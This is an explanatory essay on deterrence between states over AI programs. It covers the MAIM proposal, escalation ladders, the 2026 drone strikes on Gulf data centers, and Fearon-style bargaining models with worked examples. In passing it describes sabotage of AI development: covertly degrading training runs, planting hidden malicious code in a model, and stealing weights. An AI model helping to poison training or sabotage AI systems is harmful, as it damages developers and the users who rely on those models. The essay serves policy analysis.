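# Why a rival would test a doubted threat to strike its AI program

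## Threats to strike AI programs, and the basic terms

A state that fears a rival's work on artificial intelligence (AI) can threaten to stop that work by force. It may threaten to corrupt the rival's models during training, cut power to the data centers that house them, or bomb those data centers. The threat is an attempt at deterrence. The threatening state would rather not carry it out, and hopes the rival will believe it and hold its program back.

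A rival may not believe a threat to strike its AI program. Attacking a major power's AI industry could start a war, possibly between states with nuclear weapons, so the rival has reason to doubt that anyone would run that risk to stop a technology project. If it decides that the threat is probably a bluff, it can continue the program and see whether an attack follows.

The *developer* is the state whose AI program is under threat, and the *threatener* is the state that threatens to sabotage or attack it. A *strike* is any forcible interference with an AI program, from a cyberattack to bombing. Whether anyone believes the threat depends a good deal on which kind of strike is threatened.

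### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known version of the idea dates from March 2025, when Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They worry about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, because a state that had it alone might be able to dominate every other state. They argue that if one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals will therefore sabotage the effort before it succeeds.

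The sabotage can start with hackers covertly degrading a training run (the long computation that produces a model) and escalate to physical attacks on data centers. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a wider range of attacks in order of escalation. He starts with cyberattacks, followed by untraceable sabotage, such as paying local criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, then assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes, and finally nuclear weapons, used either against AI sites or high in the atmosphere to burn out electronics across a continent. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before.

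The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can still destroy the other after absorbing a first attack. But nuclear retaliation punishes an attack that has already destroyed the victim's cities, while sabotage under MAIM is supposed to prevent the feared harm. The threatener still has something to save by acting, which ought to make the threat easier to believe. However, it has to use force first, against a state that has not attacked it, and has to decide when. A nuclear detonation is obvious, but Delaney points out that an AI program offers no such clear moment. Even recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, sets in gradually, and a developer could enlarge its training runs a little at a time so that no single step looks like the one to attack.

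Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made two claims that people often treat as one. The first, a descriptive claim, is that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so the leading powers already live under MAIM whether they like it or not. The second is a recommendation that states should make the arrangement more stable. A reader can accept either claim without the other. Only the descriptive claim matters for whether a developer will test a threat.

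### Who threatens whom

Delaney breaks the descriptive claim into three premises and gives each a rough probability. In his version, the United States leads in AI and China makes the threat.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. By this he means that the Communist Party falls or that China ceases to be a great power. He gives this about 70%.
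2. If China does expect that, it will act, and its attacks will set American AI development back by at least six months. About 60%.
3. If both of these hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war. Again about 60%.

Multiplying 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 gives about a 25% chance that MAIM holds the United States back. These figures are one analyst's judgments, and he presents them as such. Although he does not state it, they also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States defies it. If the chance of an effective attack is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and the United States then refuses to back down four times in ten, the result is about 17%, which is not much smaller than the chance that the threat works.

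The premises depend on one another more than multiplying their probabilities suggests. Delaney grants that China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. And if Washington thought that China would very likely attack and that the United States would then yield, its best course might be not to race, at least not visibly, and there would be no strike. One reason he gives for why the third premise might fail is that American leaders may think, perhaps wrongly, that China is bluffing.

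Each premise is open to dispute, including the first. Delaney's main argument for it is that a state whose AI systems had taken over AI research could turn a small lead into an unbeatable one. His main argument against it is that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon a rival has. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, is more doubtful about easy dominance. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks) would not turn into geopolitical power by itself. A government would have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost, and would sometimes fail. A threatener that shared this view would have less reason to fear a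 rival's program or fight over it.

Stokes also considers the reverse case, in which China is the developer and the United States makes the threat. He recommends that the United States run a scenario exercise to test "when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes on how a state that has fallen behind could act against the leader's systems, including by physical infiltration and cyberattack. In the quoted passages, Stokes reasons that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The headline goes further than the CNAS summary, which recommends rehearsing the decision. Delaney says the logic fits any pair of rivals. He adds that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it has little hope of competing.

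Both analysts write about states, though private companies make many of the important decisions about AI in the United States. Delaney still treats the country as one actor, arguing that Washington would take much more control if China began attacking American data centers.

### No declared threat, but real attacks

As far as public reporting shows, no government has declared that it will strike a rival's AI program to keep it from reaching superintelligence. Official American statements are competitive but do not go that far. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) quotes the phrase "AI arms race" from a January 2026 strategy memorandum, but the sentence it comes from concerns how fast the military can swap out parts of its own systems. The memorandum has a classified annex, so the public part may not reveal all of the Pentagon's plans. This hardly matters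 for deterrence, because a threat can deter a developer only if the developer knows about it. In October President Trump set up a federal task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". According to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), its stated purpose is to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States keeps its lead, and the announcement as Xinhua reports it contains no threat. Trump and Xi Jinping also discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and, as CNAS notes, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

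The threat to strike a rival's AI program is still only something that analysts predict and propose, but data centers have already been attacked. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran retaliated across the region, and in early March its drones damaged Amazon's cloud facilities. Fortune (2026) reported on March 3 that, according to Amazon, drones had "directly struck" two of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another had come down near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. Banking, payments and delivery apps in the region suffered outages.

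On March 31 Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American technology firms in the Gulf. On April 2 they announced that they had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai and an Amazon one in Bahrain (bne IntelliNews, *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres*, 2026). By early August, Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centers in the region, one of them Iranian (CNN, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*, 2026). Data centers have also been attacked in Russia and Ukraine (Hall, *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*, 2026).

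None of the reasons Iran gave concerned stopping anyone from building more powerful AI. Fortune (2026) reported on March 9 that, after that month's attacks, an Iranian news agency pointed to such sites' role in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. In April the Guards spoke of revenge for what they called assassinations, and Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) adds that they had warned of attacks on such firms if American and Israeli strikes continued. In July they hit the Bahrain site again and cited Amazon's work for American military intelligence. Iran also wanted to cause economic harm, and CNN quotes an analyst who thinks the attacks undermine confidence in the Gulf as a place for AI investment. That may well slow some AI projects as a side effect.

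The attacks show that a state with fairly cheap weapons can put a large data center out of action. An insurance executive told CNN that these buildings are in effect giant warehouses full of expensive equipment, and that little can be done to harden them against bombs and drones. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe them as large, fixed and dependent on local power and water, and add that an adversary might attack one to "signal resolve".

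It is less clear how far this applies to a strike on the United States or China. Iran was already at war, and its targets were in small neighboring states. Vogt and Kollars note that both AI powers keep most of their data centers inside their own borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Operators can also move data and computing work to another site when one goes down, so a program may survive the loss of a building.

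### The terms of the argument

Whether a threatener will carry out its threat depends on its *resolve*, its willingness to accept the losses that doing so would bring. Resolve rises with what the threatener thinks is at stake in the rival's program and falls with what it expects to lose by fighting. The threatener knows its own resolve fairly well, but the developer can only estimate it and has reason to distrust what the threatener says, because a bluffing government would say the same things as a serious one. *Private information* is what one side knows about its own resolve or strength that the other side does not. Theorists model this by imagining several possible versions of the same state, such as a resolved one and a bluffing one, that the rival cannot tell apart. Each version is called a *type*.

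A *test* is a step forward in the program that the developer takes partly to learn whether the threatener will enforce its threat. The developer usually wants the progress for its own sake too.

Fighting hurts both sides, so there are normally some settlements that both prefer to it. These settlements make up the *bargaining range*. Suppose the quarrel is over how large an AI program the developer may run, on a scale from 0 (none) to 100 (no limits). The developer wants a high number and the threatener a low one, and each values an outcome in proportion to its place on the scale. Suppose also that a strike and any fighting that follows would have a 60% chance of ending the program and a 40% chance of leaving it untouched. The developer can then expect a program of 40 on average. If its losses from the fighting are equivalent to 10 points, conflict is worth 30 to the developer, so it will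 accept any agreed limit of 30 or more.

The threatener can expect 60 from the same conflict, minus its own costs. If those costs are 20, conflict is worth 40 to it, so it will accept any program up to 60, which leaves it at least 40. The bargaining range runs from 30 to 60, and both sides would do better with any limit inside that range than by fighting.

Now suppose the threatener's costs are private information, so the developer does not know which type of threatener it faces. A more resolved type, which puts the cost of conflict at only 5, would tolerate a program of at most 45. A developer that runs a program of 55 is therefore safe from the first type but would be struck by the second. The formal model addresses why it might go to 55 anyway.

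A developer can doubt a threat on two grounds. It may doubt the threatener's ability, perhaps because the malware might not get in, or because the developer has moved its computers underground or spread its training over many sites. Or it may doubt the threatener's will, and suspect that a government able to do the damage would shrink from the consequences. In the example, the 60% chance of success represents ability, and will depends mostly on the strike's cost of 20. If the developer thinks a strike would succeed only 20% of the time, it will conclude that the threatener has nothing to gain by striking even an unlimited program, because the expected benefit of 20 only equals the cost. It will conclude the same if it thinks the strike would succeed 60% of the time but cost the threatener 60.

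A threatener can dispel doubts about its ability by demonstrating it or letting others do so, as when Iran's drones showed that data centers are vulnerable, but it has no comparable way to demonstrate its will.

Which doubt weighs more also depends on the kind of strike. Delaney observes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, whereas physical attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms. The developer will therefore mostly wonder whether a threatened hack would work. A missile that reaches a data center will wreck it, so the doubt about a missile strike is whether anyone would order it.

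## Why a threat to strike an AI program is easily doubted

### The cost of attacking a nuclear-armed state

A government that orders a strike on a nuclear power's AI program accepts some risk of nuclear war, and using hackers instead of missiles may not remove that risk. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 US nuclear posture review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data center would probably be riskier still. The government making the threat may therefore be too frightened to carry it out. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

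An American threat against China runs into the same problem. At an online event in September 2026, Stokes discussed ways to stop a Chinese breakthrough, up to physical attacks on data centers. He conceded that such measures could draw both countries into full-scale war, as the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reported in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告：真打就反擊美本土* (2026). The next day Hu Xijin, a former editor-in-chief of China's Global Times, wrote that China should treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war and hit back at American bases in the region and the United States itself. Hu is a commentator who does not decide Chinese policy, and he said his aim was to deter. But American planners would have to allow for the chance that China's leaders agree with him.

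The developer can work out most of these dangers, but it cannot see how the threatener's leaders weigh them or how much retaliation they would tolerate. Part of the danger depends on how hard the developer would hit back, which the developer knows better than the threatener does. But Karl Mueller of RAND, an American policy research organization, thinks neither side is likely to know beforehand exactly where the threshold for a nuclear response lies, though he is sure that some attacks are too subtle or limited to bring much risk of one (chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

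The threatener could start well below that threshold. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of MAIM, recommends applying pressure in steps, so that early acts of sabotage demonstrate the threatener's willingness to go further. It also argues that a vague threat can still work. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival seems keen to test how destructive an attack would have to be.

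That example supports the critics at least as much. It is the same kind of warning that Wildeford and Delaney cite, and if it keeps foreign hackers from taking down the American power grid, it should also discourage them from crippling American data centers. A developer may take early sabotage as proof that the threatener will commit minor sabotage, but of little else.

### Whether advanced AI is worth a war

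Resolve also depends on how much the threatener cares about the dispute. If it cares twice as much as the developer supposes, the loss of 20 points in the earlier example amounts to only 10. So a developer could estimate the damage of a war perfectly and still misjudge the threatener's resolve.

In another chapter of the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that there is less to fight over than many people suppose. He starts from Thomas Schelling's observation that nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. AGI would change that only if it gave its owner either a first strike that eliminates the other side's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defense against them.

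Fearon thinks neither a disarming strike nor a perfect defense is likely. A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can test under real conditions, so he does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender can also use decoys and isolate its command systems from outside networks. If hackers disabled those systems anyway, the effect would be temporary, and the attacker would have to follow up with a physical attack. A perfect defense seems even harder to him. Some missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that lost confidence in its missiles could smuggle small warheads into the enemy's country or deliver them to its ports by undersea drone.

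Fearon also doesn't think an AI-driven economic boom would give a state much military leverage over a nuclear-armed rival. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet the United States, with thousands more warheads, cannot safely invade it or make it stop developing nuclear weapons. Fearon allows that AGI might help a state seize territory of marginal importance, and that his argument would fail if AGI made highly effective mind control possible. If his argument holds, a nuclear power that came second in AI would still be safe from conquest, so it would have much less reason to start a war to avoid coming second.

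He also compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation, and the side that cares more can outbid one with stronger conventional forces. A developer would want to know how much risk the threatener would accept, which depends on how much the threatener minds losing the lead in AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja reject Fearon's premise. They think a state with sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence, mainly by inventing and fielding new weapons faster than its rivals, rather than through any particular one. Nobody can settle the disagreement in advance, but Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs and expectations about AGI matter more for deterrence than the facts. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence has the same motive to attack as one who is right. Mueller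 cites Japan, which desperation drove into a disastrous war in 1941, and finds it plausible that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in AI would feel similarly.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese experts do not yet see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage coming. Mazarr, of RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports on official Chinese thinking agree on this point. These experts regard the competition as gradual and think putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr adds that this could change if a single dramatic threshold came into view.

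Hendrycks and Khoja answer that many American security analysts already understand the stakes, and that one should assume their Chinese counterparts do too. They note that intelligence services and cyber commands need little reason to spy on a rival's technology and prepare attacks on it, so the means of sabotage will probably be ready. It is much harder to tell whether a head of government would risk a war on the analysts' advice. The developer can read what Chinese or American experts publish, but a few people would make the decision, and the developer does not know their views, which could change after one alarming briefing.

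### Copying the leader instead of stopping it

A threatener that does fear falling behind may still have a better option than a strike. Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first and then making better use of it. That strategy would make spying on American laboratories a priority and attacking them counterproductive. He adds that Chinese leaders might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

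AI is easier to copy than most military technology because a trained model is stored as files of numbers, called weights, which a thief can copy. Wildeford and Delaney judged that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report that AI companies were generally thought to have reached level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale. The two philosophers thought that reaching level 4 or 5 would take far more than a few months of quick fixes.

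A threatener has less reason to strike a program it could copy. In the earlier example, a strike has a 60% chance of ending the program and loses the threatener 20 points. Suppose the developer runs an unlimited program, which would normally leave the threatener with nothing, but the threatener could recover 70 of its 100 points by copying it. A successful strike would then gain the threatener only the other 30. A 60% chance of gaining 30 is worth 18, less than the 20 lost by striking, so the threatener holds back. If it could recover only 50 points by copying, a strike would gain it 30 on average, so striking would be worthwhile.

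The threatener knows whether it has spies or hackers inside the developer's laboratories, but the developer often does not. The threatener also has good reason to keep this secret, because a developer that learned of the leak would close it.

Hendrycks and Khoja think that fast-following works only while the gap between rivals stays small, and that the gap may widen once AI systems do AI research on their own. Delaney objects that China has less computing power and might not be able to compete even with the same models. Hendrycks and Khoja also suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of stealing or sabotaging its rivals' best models. Securing models against theft could therefore make a strike more likely.

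Stealing a model leaves the developer's program running. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that theft is still a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. That may reduce the developer's reward for getting ahead, but a developer that expects only theft has much less reason to stop than one that expects an attack.

### What a strike would achieve

In March 2025, Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr published a critique of the MAIM proposal at RAND, soon after it appeared. In a later summary, Mazarr said the basic threat "just isn't credible", because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

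Cyberattacks have different limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants deterrence to prevent advanced AI altogether, so it has no obvious motive to understate what sabotage can do. Yet its *Refining MAIM* (2025) concludes that sabotage would probably only delay a program. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, and if they find damage they can go back to the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. MIRI also cites tabletop exercises in which players represented the United States and China. The two sides commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued at a slower pace. The essay reports that unrestricted spying, hacking or even missile strikes had not stopped AI development in any game observed, though it acknowledges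 that the sample is small.

Real cyber operations have a similar record. Sulmeyer, in *Artificial intelligence and the risk of strategic cyberattack*, writes that they have rarely had broad and lasting strategic effects, partly because attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do. AI may change this, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that nobody yet knows whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

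A threatener that is close behind can still gain a good deal from a delay if it uses the time to catch up, but it is less clear that the prospect of a delay would restrain the developer. MIRI doubts that it would deter a highly motivated state that thinks world dominance is within reach.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider AI programs much more fragile than this. The most advanced models require billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers so large and hot that a developer cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories was remarkably lax when they wrote, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and slow its research. Mueller agrees that protection is expensive and that an attacker can pick whichever weak point remains. Delaney adds that a threatener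 could more cheaply plant hidden malicious code in a training run, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the developer unable to trust its own model for military work.

These weaknesses may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to let developers match today's best models without huge data centers, and striking data centers does not stop that progress. Frelinger and Mueller urge the United States to make its AI industry more resilient in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), which would reduce what an attacker could gain.

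However, hardening could leave the threatener with only missiles if it stopped covert sabotage and cyberattacks from working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a future project that uses large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws in its software, while better surveillance and physical security keep saboteurs out. They call a situation where only missiles remain dangerously unstable. The threatener might wrongly conclude that a particular data center was training the most advanced model yet, and risk nuclear escalation to destroy it. Hardening also gives the developer a new reason to doubt the threat, because it removes the attacks that the threatener would be most willing to carry out.

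Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr go further, arguing that even a credible threat might fail because a developer would lose its program whether it gave in or carried on and was struck. If that is right, a little doubt is enough to justify carrying on. But the argument holds only if the developer loses nothing besides the program. In the earlier example it also lost 10 points from the fighting, and a real war could do it far more harm. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined developer, which would have to spend money on defenses instead of research. If it also ignored early attacks, other states would know its intentions and could justify harsher measures.

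Each side knows something the other does not about what a strike would achieve. The threatener knows what malware it has already planted, and the developer knows where it keeps its backups. Neither side has experience with a large attack on an AI industry.

### Warnings that led to nothing

A developer may also doubt a threat because similar threats have not been carried out. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Mueller writes that the past decade has many examples of American and Russian leaders who drew a red line and did not follow through when a rival crossed it.

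These records are public, but the reasons behind them often are not. A government may let a warning lapse because it was bluffing, decided the issue wasn't worth a fight, or privately got something in return. The threatener knows which explanation is true, but the developer sees only that nothing happened. A government that let a minor matter go might still fight over one it thought would decide its survival, so its past inaction is weak evidence of how it would respond to a rival's AI program.

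Current norms against physical attacks on civilian AI projects add to the doubt. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change as officials come to understand what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They concede that a threat tied to a term as vague as "AGI" would have little effect. They want governments to explain in continuing talks what they will not tolerate, and say early attacks would make this clear if the talks fail.

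Delaney thinks a threat can also work without being precise or certain. NATO has no clear rule about what a Russian jet or drone must do before a member state shoots it down, yet he thinks Russia would be bolder if it knew that nothing would happen. But Russia at least knows that NATO members regard their airspace as worth defending. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM depends on a similar belief, because a developer will not expect its rivals to attack unless it thinks they see advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to dominance. Little in the record would persuade a developer that does not already believe this.

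### Shared doubts and private information

The threatener and the developer share many of these doubts. Neither government knows whether a cyberattack on data centers would lead to nuclear war, or how long a bombed program would take to recover. The threatener may not even know how advanced the program is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) stresses that states cannot reliably observe one another's progress. This uncertainty can make a strike less attractive, but the developer cannot resolve it by pushing ahead and watching what the threatener decides, because the threatener does not know the answers either.

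So far the chance that a strike would end the program has been 60%. Suppose this is the average of two equally likely cases. If the threatener's malware works well, a strike has a 90% chance of success, and if it works badly, the chance is 30%. As long as neither side knows which is true, the threatener has to act on 60%. With costs of 20, it will tolerate a program of up to 60, and a developer that knows those costs can work out the limit.

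Now suppose the threatener tests its malware in secret and learns how well it works. If it works well, conflict is worth 90 minus 20, or 70, to the threatener, which will tolerate a program of no more than 30. If it works badly, conflict is worth only 10, and the threatener will tolerate a program of up to 90. The malware is the same as before, but the developer could now be facing either of two types of threatener. A program of 60 would provoke a strike only if the malware works well.

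Beliefs can divide threateners into types in the same way. Nobody knows whether Fearon or Hendrycks is right about nuclear deterrence, but the threatener's leaders know which of them they agree with, and the developer doesn't know which view those leaders hold. The leaders also know how much retaliation they would accept and whether they expect to copy what they do not destroy. Bargaining models often reduce all of this to a single number, how much the threatener would lose by fighting relative to what it thinks is at stake. Only the threatener knows this number, so the developer has to decide how far to go without it.

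## Why a doubting developer gains by pushing ahead

### A yes-or-no choice

Suppose at first that the developer can only stop or advance. Count stopping as 0. If the developer advances and the threatener does nothing, the developer gains an amount G. If the threatener strikes, the developer loses an amount L. The developer puts the probability that the threat is real at q, so on average advancing is worth

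(1 − q) × G − q × L

A developer expects to gain from advancing whenever q, its estimate of the chance of a strike, is below G/(G + L), where G is the prize if no strike comes and L is the loss if one does. If G is 10 and L is 40, the cut-off is 20%. A developer that puts the chance of a strike at 10% expects 9 − 4 = 5 points from advancing, so it goes ahead. At 30% it expects 7 − 12 = −5 points, so it stops. If the prize rises to 40 and the possible loss stays the same, the cut-off rises to 50%.

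A developer can therefore take a threat seriously and still defy it. If its cut-off is 50%, it advances even when it thinks a strike is 45% likely. Delaney's rough figures put the chance of an effective Chinese attack at 42%. A developer that accepted this estimate would stop if its prize were 10 but not if it were 40.

Analysts disagree widely about q. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a survey of ways to reassure rivals, lists Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), among those who think preventive attacks most likely. Mazarr, who doesn't find the threat credible, would presumably put q much lower. Patell and Guest think a threatener might accept a risk of nuclear war if it feared for its survival as a country. But they say it may be unsure whether AI can give one state lasting dominance over the rest, whether the developer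 is on course to gain that dominance, and whether the developer would use it to destroy other countries.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives another reason to expect a low q, arguing that leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. But it also allows that fear of a rival's first strike, even if unfounded, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. So q could stay low for years and then rise suddenly.

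Stopping may also leave the developer worse off than before, because a rival could use the pause to overtake it. Suppose stopping costs the developer 10 points. Relative to stopping, an unpunished advance then gains 20 points instead of 10, and a strike costs 30 instead of 40. The cut-off rises from 20% to 20/50, or 40%. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr describe an extreme case in which a strike leaves the developer no worse off than stopping would, so the cut-off is 100%.

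### Choosing how far to go

A developer can usually choose how large a step to take. In the earlier example, one type of threatener would tolerate a program of up to 60 and a more resolved type only 45, while conflict was worth 30 to the developer. A program of 45 is safe from both. If the developer goes to 60, it gains 15 against the less resolved type, but against the more resolved type it drops from 45 to 30 and loses 15. G and L are both 15, so the developer should go to 60 if it thinks the more resolved type is less than 50% likely. A program of 55 would carry the same risk for a smaller gain.

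In reality, the threatener's resolve could lie anywhere along a scale. James Fearon, whose doubts about AI and nuclear deterrence came up earlier, solved this more general problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which examines why rational states fight at all when there is normally a bargaining range.

In his model, the two states dispute a number x between 0 and 1, which is the 0-to-100 scale used so far divided by 100. The developer (his state A) wants a high x and the threatener (his state B) wants a low one. The developer picks x and imposes it as a *fait accompli*, a change made without asking. The threatener then accepts it or fights.

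- If the threatener accepts, the developer gets x and the threatener gets 1 − x.
- If the threatener fights, the developer gets p − cA and the threatener gets 1 − p − cB.

Here p is the probability that the developer wins the war. The winner, whichever side it is, imposes the outcome it likes best. The costs of war are cA for the developer and cB for the threatener.

The threatener fights when fighting is worth more to it than accepting, which means when cB is less than x − p. A developer that knew cB would choose x = p + cB, the largest program the threatener would tolerate, and there would be no war. But only the threatener knows cB. The developer knows p, its own costs, and how likely each possible value of cB is.

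Write H(z) for the probability that cB is below z. A program of size x then carries a risk of war of H(x − p), and the developer's expected payoff is

H(x − p) × (p − cA) + (1 − H(x − p)) × x

The first part is the chance of war multiplied by what war is worth to the developer. The second is the chance of peace multiplied by the program it gets to keep. A larger x makes peace more rewarding but also less likely. Theorists call this the *risk-return trade-off*, in which the developer accepts some chance of war for a better result if the threatener gives way.

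To find the best x, compare what a slightly larger program would add with what it would put at risk. The developer enjoys the addition only if the threatener accepts, which has probability 1 − H(x − p). The risk comes from threateners at the very edge of their tolerance, which the extra step would push into fighting. How many of the possible threateners lie there depends on h(x − p), where h is the probability density of cB, meaning how tightly its possible values cluster around a given point. If one of them fights, the developer drops from x to p − cA, a loss of x − p + cA. At the best x the gain and the risk balance:

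h(x − p) / (1 − H(x − p)) = 1 / (x − p + cA)

Fearon assumes that the left side never falls as x rises, which is true of many common distributions, so the two sides balance at one point at most. If h(0) is greater than 1/cA, the developer does best to stay at x = p, which even a threatener with no costs of war would accept. If a larger program is still worth the risk at x = 1, the developer takes everything. The developer avoids all risk of war only by staying at p, and Fearon proves that this is never its best choice if cA is small enough.

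### A worked example

Suppose the two sides have an even chance of winning a war (p = 0.5) and that war would cost the developer 0.1. The threatener's cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 0.4. Every possible threatener would accept a program of 0.5, so the developer can safely have that much. If the developer goes to 0.6, a threatener with a cost below 0.1 will fight, so the chance of war is one in four.

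| Size of program (x) | Risk of war | Developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.400 |

The developer's best choice is 0.65, which gives it a 62.5% chance of keeping a program of 0.65 and a 37.5% chance of a war worth 0.4, for an average of 0.556. So a rational developer with accurate beliefs ends up at war more than a third of the time, for an average gain of less than 0.06.

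Most of that gain comes from the first part of the advance. Going from 0.60 to 0.65 adds only about 0.006 but raises the risk of war from 25% to 37.5%. In the calculation, the developer is risk-neutral, valuing a sure 0.5 and a coin toss between 0 and 1 equally. A developer that disliked risk would stop short of 0.65.

The threatener would get 0.5 from a program of 0.5, but it gets only about 0.378 on average when the developer goes to 0.65. Its loss of 0.122 is more than twice the developer's gain of 0.056, and the difference is the two sides' combined expected costs of war.

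How far the developer goes depends heavily on its own cost of war. In this example, the best x is 0.5 plus half the difference between 0.4 and cA. If cA is 0.3 instead of 0.1, the developer goes only to 0.55. The risk of war falls to 12.5%, and the expected payoff, 0.506, is barely higher than the safe payoff. If cA is 0.4, the developer stays at 0.5 and there is no risk of war, even though the threatener is no more resolved.

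Fearon measures these costs relative to the stakes, so a developer that values AI more has a lower cA. Suppose a developer with a cA of 0.4, which takes no risk, comes to value AI four times as much. The expected damage stays the same, but its cA falls to 0.1 and it now accepts a 37.5% risk of war.

If the threatener also comes to value AI four times as much, its possible costs shrink to a range of 0 to 0.1, and the developer is again better off staying at 0.5. A general belief that AI is immensely important therefore need not make a test more likely. The developer has more reason to test the threat if it holds this belief more strongly than it thinks the threatener does. In a related 2021 result, Iris Malone and William Spaniel found that uncertainty about how much a rival values the issue can lead cautious states to make safer offers, even when the stakes are high, according to a summary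 by PoliSciData, a website for political science textbooks.

The developer would also act differently if it knew more. Suppose it could narrow the threatener's cost to between 0.1 and 0.3, which leaves the average at 0.2. It would then choose a program of 0.6, which every remaining type would accept, so there would be no war. Both sides would do better on average than in the original example. The developer can't get this information just by asking. Fearon shows that statements the threatener can make at no loss to itself would not change the developer's choice.

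### How well the model fits an AI program

Fearon's x can take any value between 0 and 1. Much about an AI program also varies by degree, including the number of chips, the size of training runs and the range of military uses. Rivals can also trade concessions on other matters. Fearon thinks that states could divide most disputes if they wanted to, and notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. He concedes that politics can make this difficult. The Franco-Prussian War arose from a quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, in which alternating between the two candidates was presumably never proposed.

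In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) argue that the reward in a race for a powerful new technology may be so large, and may shift power so abruptly, that it makes little sense to think of the rivals as bargaining over shares of a pie.

If they are right and there is nothing between 0 and 1, both sides in the worked example would rather fight than give way, because war is worth 0.4 to the developer and between 0.1 and 0.5 to the threatener, while letting the other side have everything is worth 0. This would be true even if each knew exactly how resolved the other was, so the developer would have nothing to test. An agreement to share the benefits could create some middle ground, but only if the threatener trusted the developer to keep its word once it had the technology.

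Each description could be right at a different stage. A somewhat larger training run might shift the balance of power a little, while one that set off rapid self-improvement might shift it entirely. Fearon's trade-off would then describe the earlier training runs better than the last one.

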